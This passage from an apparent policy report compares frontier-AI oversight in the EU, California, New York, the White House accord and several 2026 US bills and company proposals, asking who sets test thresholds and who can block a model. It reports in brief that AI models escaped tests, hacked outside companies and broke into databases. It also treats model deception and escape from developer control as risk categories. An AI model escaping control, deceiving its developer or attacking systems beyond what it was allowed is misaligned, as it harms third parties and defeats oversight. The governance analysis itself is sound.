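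Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it ends when an agent starts attacking real computers. It could also argue that the incidents revealed risks in models already on sale. Either way, the dispute would mainly be about containment. A case about a company that had set its risk tiers too high would better show whether the AI Office is willing to overrule a developer's threshold.

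### California's definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Lawfare describes its aim as bringing public oversight to models that a few companies have developed largely out of public view. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strict rules, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face those rules but not California's. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

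The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
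- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a level of severity but no acceptable probability. A model with a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing such an incident and a model with a one in a million chance could both pose a catastrophic risk, and the law has no rule for which of them a company may release. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model in 1,000 unrelated frauds that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

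Only the legislature can change these definitions, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. This gives elected politicians more control than the EU's procedure does, but makes updates slower.

### What California can enforce

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, review it every year and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, which is a small sum for the largest developers.

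The company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore allows a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, which replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one, as long as the company explains it. Because the state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules but not for weakening them, a company that worries about penalties has a reason to promise less.

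*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The brief also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

SB 53 is weaker than some of its supporters wanted. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers then weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but two industry groups opposed it outright, and three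 others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

California has passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved independent verification organisations (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A court may consider an audit if someone later sues the developer, but the audit does not decide the case. The state must publish its criteria for approving these organisations by May 2027. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and meet independence standards. Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, and no state law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

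In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by 16 November whether to make verification mandatory. He also asked about placing auditors inside companies. Moses warns that any binding standard would face resistance from a federal Justice Department task force that targets state AI laws.

### New York and Illinois

FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law. The RAISE Act uses the same figures for training compute, revenue and catastrophic harm. As in California, the definitions are in the statute, so changing them would ordinarily take a new law.

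New York's law will be stricter than California's in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. But developers will still write their own frameworks and choose the thresholds in them.

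Illinois has followed the same general approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three states' laws together because they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's benchmarks into a statute, but a weaker one against a limit on acceptable harm.

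### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. The guide takes its approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law is supposed to produce evidence that helps legislators write better rules later.

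Singer, Ziosi and colleagues find that several risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now serious and well documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They name three things that California still has to do: strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to settle some basic matters, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. Detail is important for enforcement because nobody can show that a company has broken a vague promise.

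The problem with incident reports comes partly from SB 53's definitions. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident when it causes death or injury. A developer whose model escaped from a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone would probably have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could therefore miss the warnings that would be most useful for adjusting a threshold before a disaster.

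The guide is about implementation, so it does not measure how well each developer complied in the first year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. This is compatible with ARI's criticism, because incident reports and whistleblower protection can expose a false claim even though the state has no right to test models. The guide discloses that, since working on it, one of its 13 writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. It also discloses that another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

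### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

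1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

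Under this text, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer's control is meant to block the release of any model that scores above 80 on a biology test, when a score of 50 would already be dangerous. An auditor could find that the control works perfectly, and the accord does not ask the auditor to judge whether 80 is the right threshold.

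A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord for the government. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously led the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

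The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. One member is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

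### Who writes the accord's standards, and whether a company can be punished

The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They will announce a plan for their technical controls by the same date. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says that the companies committed to "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan notes that the audits have no completion date.

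The companies will write these standards. The accord has them meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and neither the accord nor the December statement requires a public body to approve the result. The task force can comment, and Clayton helps lead a working group on the accord. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that communication with the companies will now run through the industry's Frontier Model Forum. It also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Since the standards are internal, each company could adopt a different minimum.

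The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Semafor calls it nonbinding in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not name a punishment.

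The government can also put pressure on companies through powers that don't come from the accord. The FTC can already sue businesses that deceive the public, so a developer that broke a specific public promise might face a case. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed how much harm officials can do to a company through export controls. These powers may make the signatories more careful.

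### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, Trump vowed not to stifle AI, which he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. The administration argues that the companies understand their models best and can act at once, while regulation could slow America down.

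Speed is an advantage. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. The EU's experts took most of a year to draft the Code, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce the rules behind the Code. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and a company can do it on time without ever publishing the auditor's findings.

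Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord is inadequate because it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports his objection, since the companies decide what to monitor, how strict to be and whom to hire as an auditor. The administration can answer that the accord is only a beginning, since the signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it "a start", but Sacks treated it as a finished success.

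Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, shares part of Wheeler's concern. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he accepts that self-regulation can work and expects the task force to let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. But he predicts that nobody will trust six companies that define safety, choose the measures and judge their own results. He thinks that, left alone, they would measure only how far AI can develop itself, how dangerous its technical abilities are, and how controllable it is. They might neglect leaks of personal data or harm to children.

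Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre help choose what to measure. He would also admit banks, hospitals and public-interest groups as members, who could take a rejected proposal to a government overseer. These changes would widen the debate about tests, but the companies could still make the final decision on the limits unless the overseer could overrule them.

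### Who holds each task

The column on state laws follows California, which New York and Illinois broadly resemble.

| Task | European Union | State laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining which models a rule covers | Legislators set the compute threshold, and the Commission can change it or designate models | The legislature | The companies, by choosing to sign |
| Choosing the tests | Developers, following the Code's methods; the AI Office can use its own | Developers | Developers |
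| Setting the limit | Developers, subject to the AI Office's assessment | Developers | Developers |
| Running the tests | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Developers, with outside evaluators if they wish | Developers; hired auditors check the controls |
| Enforcing the result | The Commission, which can fine a developer or restrict a model | The attorney general, who can seek fines for false statements or broken frameworks | Nobody, under the accord itself |

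## The proposals of 2026 compared

Nearly every American proposal of 2026 would take some of the work of setting limits away from developers. They differ on who would pick the tests, set the limits and pay, and on who could block a release. None is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

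### Hassabis's standards body

The most detailed plan for an industry-funded body came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body that would resemble FINRA and work under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for a great deal of computing. The plan has four stages:

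1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the review has proved effective and robust, a frontier model must pass it before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every quarter at first. It develops the early tests in consultation with the labs and later writes its own held-out tests.

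Benchmarks would therefore determine who is covered as well as who passes. The body would update the coverage threshold as models improve, which keeps the burden off small companies but can let dangerous models through. Suppose the threshold is 70 points and the body reviews a model that scores 72. A year later the best models score 90, and the body raises the threshold to 85. A start-up's new model that scores 75 then needs no review, although it is more capable than the one the body reviewed a year earlier. Exempting it is sensible only if software companies and health agencies have used the year to prepare for such models. A second, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would solve the problem.

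Hassabis describes the approach as technically focused. He does not propose a level of acceptable risk or say who should choose it, so in practice the board would choose it by setting the pass mark. He writes that technologists alone should not settle the deeper questions AI raises, but he means questions such as how the economy should work after AI has transformed it. The pass mark is a smaller question of the same kind, because it determines how much danger the public must accept.

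The voluntary start is a weakness. The developers most likely to stay out are those that expect a bad result or want to catch up with their rivals. Taking part may also delay releases. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a 30-day wait takes up a third of that period, unless the review runs alongside the company's own checks. A new body that depends on volunteer companies for both money and models also has a reason not to write tests they would fail.

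Nobody yet knows how well the tests work. A compulsory test that wrongly failed a useful model would do real damage, and a few voluntary rounds could expose such errors with little harm. But the plan sets no date for making the review compulsory and does not specify who would decide that the tests worked well enough. If the labs had a say in that decision, they could prolong the voluntary stage. Congress could prevent this by fixing a date in advance.

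The labs' role in writing the first tests matters for the same reason. The body would make the review compulsory once it had worked well, so the first compulsory tests might be largely ones the labs had helped design. Hassabis wants independent held-out tests "eventually", but the body would need them most when failing scores first began to block releases.

He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so this part of the plan would probably need a clear legal basis and a public supervisor.

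According to Claims Journal, Hassabis's plan won praise from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who are usually rivals. The plan would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the threshold, so it is not an obvious attempt to keep out small competitors, though Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit is a reason to be suspicious of such agreement. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a standards body of their own. Without a public supervisor, this body would be equivalent to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, with no guarantee that its standards would become compulsory.

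### The Treasury's plan

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was partly a response to complaints from AI companies that the government's restrictions in June were improvised and excessive.

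Officials also wanted to satisfy Wall Street, which worries about AI-assisted hacking. Under the plan, the financial and technology industries would together play a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks would act as a check on the developers, which Hassabis's plan lacks, because a bank loses money when a model helps someone break into its computers. But banks have much less at stake than the public if a model helps someone make a pathogen, so they would probably press for strict limits on hacking and leave other dangers to the developers.

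In July it was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. President Trump had not reviewed the plan, and one of his advisers, David Sacks, was already arguing against government approval of models. Sacks attributed a strong new Chinese model to America "tying itself in knots". The administration then adopted the September accord, which has no such regulator, though its task force could still propose one.

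### Keeping company money out of the specifications

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy responded to both plans in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They think that a body like FINRA could work, and that choosing the institution was never the hard part. Their main condition is that funding for the safety specifications come only from outside the industry. Companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the testing. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

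They would also require each company to commit for several years to both payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses a risk in Hassabis's plan that a company unhappy with a review could stop funding the body and withhold its next model at the same time. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because they doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept standards from an American body funded by the industry.

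Specifications and tools may be hard to keep separate, because testing software has default settings. The companies that paid for the shared software could weaken a test without changing its specification, for example by having the software allow a model only one attempt at each task by default. The specification would therefore have to cover such settings too.

Neutral funding is also hard to find. Congress can cut a budget, and charitable donors have interests of their own. A compulsory levy on developers would be more reliable, but it would break a literal reading of the rule because the money would come from AI companies. That reading seems stricter than necessary. The danger is that a company could use its money to reward or punish the people who write the standard, which it can't do when the law requires the payment and a public body distributes it. The nuclear regulator, for instance,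 has long collected fees from the plants it inspects.

The Council on Foreign Relations article differs from Hassabis's plan on what a test result means. The article calls for any new body to say plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a pass would allow a model onto the American market. These positions are compatible only if everyone understands a pass to mean that testers found no disqualifying danger, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is safe.

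### Ball's competing certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), an earlier proposal, would have several private bodies instead of one. The government would authorise and oversee these certifiers, and AI companies could choose whether to take part. A company that a certifier found to meet a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when its customers misused its models. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman runs.

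Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and would also be a bad idea for political and economic reasons. He takes no position on which approach is best, and wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking so that society can find out which works.

Ball would also regulate companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many early legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. Ball puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained a year earlier with 10²⁶. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss the newer model, but a rule for companies would cover every model a frontier developer made, including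 those kept for internal use.

Whether a company would join depends on how much it expects lawsuits to cost. If certification costs $50 million a year, a company that expects to pay $20 million a year in damages for misuse would stay out, while one that expects to pay $200 million would join. The offer therefore appeals most to companies with a high risk of being sued, which is useful if the certifier makes them safer. If it doesn't, victims lose their claim against the developer and get nothing in return.

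Competition could also weaken the standard. If one certifier's requirements cost $50 million to meet and another's cost $10 million, and both give the same legal protection, most companies will choose the cheaper one. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, and the government can decide how many certifiers to authorise. But the government would then need to know which certifiers were too lenient, so it would have to set a minimum standard for acceptable risk, either openly in a rule or case by case as it authorised them. The private bodies could compete only above that minimum.

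### FRONTIER and MONITOR

Two of the three main bills before Congress also rely on private assessors, though they would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the third, the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

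The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the proposals. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that it began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and became a separate bill within seven weeks. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in July. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* was to provide federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI.

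The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this total includes the original training and any later substantial modification. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later modified with another 2 × 10²⁵ would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The heavier duties depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous three years. The bill thus combined a compute threshold for models with a spending test closer to Ball's approach, in which the size of the company matters.

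BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, summarises the main duties in that version. Licensed independent verification organisations would have continually assessed the largest developers to make sure their safety frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could have issued an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden many state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

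Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of her revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, has not formally sponsored the new version, though Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him.

The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. If it keeps the July version's approach, a developer would write its own framework and a private assessor would decide whether it was good enough. The government's own limit would apply only in an emergency, so there could be a wide gap between it and the developer's. A developer might tolerate a one in 100 annual chance that its model contributes to a disaster. Assessors might disagree about whether that was adequate, and the Commerce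 Secretary might not consider so small a risk imminent. Nobody would be breaking the rules, even though no public body had decided that one in 100 was acceptable.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would constrain developers more. It also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing system that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current practice.

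If testers can't tell whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, an emergency power leaves the model on sale until an official finds enough evidence to stop it. A licensing system, which requires approval before release, keeps the model off the market until the developer produces enough evidence to release it. Licensing suits irreversible harms, but it also lets an administration hurt a developer it dislikes by leaving the developer's application undecided. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for decisions, published criteria and a right of appeal.

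Private assessors could give a company some protection from that kind of pressure, but if developers choose and pay them, the assessors have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies did. Licensing assessors helps if the government is willing to revoke a lenient assessor's licence. It would help more if a public body assigned assessors to developers, as the Senate once proposed for credit ratings.

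### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, either to customers or internally. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December.

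In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Maloy said developers should show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Both stressed that states could adopt stronger protections.

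Testing before internal deployment would start earlier than Hassabis's 30-day review, which begins when a company is preparing to release a model. The difference is important because a regulator that saw only finished products would miss harm done before then, such as the harm OpenAI's escaped models did in July. It would also miss a developer's use of an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which could go on for months.

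The draft would also let CAISI require a developer to specify and respect limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The choice between limiting abilities and limiting inputs involves the same trade-off as the choice between capability and compute thresholds. A rule against doubling the normal pace would be hard to apply, since METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from below that limit to above it. Officials could check a limit on computing power more easily, but a developer that found better methods could stay within it while its models improved quickly.

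Government evaluators would have advantages over the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic. The law would guarantee their place, and the Commerce Secretary could act on their findings. They would still work among the people they were assessing, which raises the risk of capture, and for an administration that may have its own reasons to favour or punish a company. The sponsors promise "due process", and its details would matter as much as the strength of the safety standard. It would help if evaluators recorded every finding in a form that political appointees could not change.

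The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers legally liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in the July attack. A legislature could adopt both this rule and Ball's plan to protect developers from lawsuits, because the two cover different events. Ball's protection applies when a customer misuses a model, rather than when the model does something its developer didn't intend.

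Liability gives a developer a reason to be stricter than the official limit, but it works poorly for the worst disasters. A company with $100 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would have less reason to prevent such a disaster than the damage would justify. The government would therefore still need the power to stop a model before a disaster happens. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

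### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its plan in June, the day after Trump signed the executive order on frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the plan's three parts. The first is "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. The second would strengthen CAISI as the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The third is a government-wide effort to make the country more resilient in computing, biological defence and cybersecurity.

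OpenAI's proposal would strengthen the public tester but change little about who sets the limits. The state laws that OpenAI would copy let developers write their own frameworks and thresholds. CAISI might find a model dangerous, but none of the proposal's three parts would give it the power to block a release. Congress would also end state experiments at a time when the states were running most of them. Companies would benefit from a single set of rules, which would save money and could give the federal government better evidence than separate state systems would.

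CAISI would need better methods for the new job, since measuring self-improvement means estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. It would also need access to a company's internal research, not just its finished models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has said that outsiders should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, so its draft bill for Congress attracted attention when Politico published it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

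Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. California uses similar figures to define the risks that a developer must report on and manage. The draft would instead make them a condition for blocking a model, which is a much harder test for a regulator to meet.

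*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order, with a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how much the order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

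The court would still hear about the danger, because the government has to prove it to get an order. But much would depend on how likely a disaster has to be before it counts as imminent. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and blocking a harmless model would cost $500 million. If we ignore the cost of blocking a dangerous model, the expected loss is $3 billion if the court leaves the model on the market and $350 million if it blocks it. On these figures, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of disaster is above about 5%, but a judge who thought "imminent" meant "probable" would refuse the order even at 30%.

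Congress would therefore set how severe a harm must be to justify an order, while judges would decide case by case how probable that harm must be. Courts are good at stopping officials who abuse their power, which is a concern after June. They are less suited to choosing a risk threshold, and they can be slow. As a compromise, the department could halt a model for a few days on its own authority and then have to justify the order in court.

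Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft also has no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The rule about payment would not prevent this, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result could still want the developer to hire it again next year.

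Hashim's other main criticism is that the draft is rigid, because the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security, and he finds that it deals with escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

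An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had openly supported since June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough," promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim thinks the company was trying to protect itself after an unpredictable government had targeted it. That is a reasonable motive for wanting a court involved, but it doesn't explain why nobody should be able to set standards for the evaluators.

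### Amodei's November plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. That power would let the government act before a dangerous model exists, whereas the October draft focused on a model's release and use. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

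A fixed wait would slow progress more as AI speeds up research. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days reduces the pace to 67–75% of what it would have been. If AI shortens development to 60 days, the same wait reduces it to 40–50%. These figures assume that the developer makes no other progress during the wait, which is unlikely. Still, the rule would become tighter without being revised, and officials could check compliance without agreeing on how to measure acceleration. They would only need to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and somebody would have to choose the benchmarks for that.

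Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, he would need to show that the policy moved away from the public interest, and no such policy yet exists. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic could afford the compliance costs more easily than a small company. But the wait would also restrict whichever developer had the strongest model, and in December that was often Anthropic. Congress would do better to ask whether the law would let Anthropic influence the definition of "much stronger" or the choice of evaluators.

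### Who would do what

The table covers the tests and limits that would determine whether a developer may train or release a model. It also lists who would pay, if the proposal makes that clear.

| Proposal | Who picks the tests | Who sets the limit | Who tests, and who pays | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | The body, through its pass mark | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories; mostly industry money | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
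| The Treasury's plan | The financial and technology industries would help set standards | The same | Undecided in July | Undecided in July |
| The Council on Foreign Relations article | Authors of specifications with no industry money | The same | Public-interest institutions; companies pay for shared tools | A question for the final design |
| Ball's private certifiers | Each certifier | Each certifier, under government oversight | The certifiers | Nobody; a company without certification lacks the legal protection |
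| FRONTIER Act, revised | The Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | The government, through its approvals | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
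| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI for its own evaluations; developers for theirs | Developers, under federal versions of state laws | CAISI and developers | Nobody, under its three main parts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, without federal standards | Congress sets the severity of harm, and a court judges the risk | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
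| Amodei's November plan | Left to legislation | Left to legislation | Outside testers and evaluators inside the labs | The government, including during training |

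## How existing safety institutes could support a new regulator

Several of these proposals would create a regulator from scratch. Its first staff would have to set limits before they had their own tests or any past cases to learn from, while developers would have years of experience with their own models. The regulator would therefore depend on developers most when it was writing its first rules.

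Khan (2026), who writes for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI would depend on developers under OpenAI's blueprint. It would develop its testing methods with them and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep final authorship. Otherwise, she argues, a neutral law would rest on the industry's benchmarks and in effect be an industry regime.

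A safety institute can reduce this dependence by lending the regulator its existing resources. However, institutes have mostly worked through voluntary testing, where a company can ignore a result it dislikes. A company that could lose months of sales because of a regulator's decision will challenge the result in court, so the evidence has to meet a higher standard than in voluntary testing.

### Tests that could survive an appeal

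Good tests take a long time to build. CAISI announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale published their first joint benchmark 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

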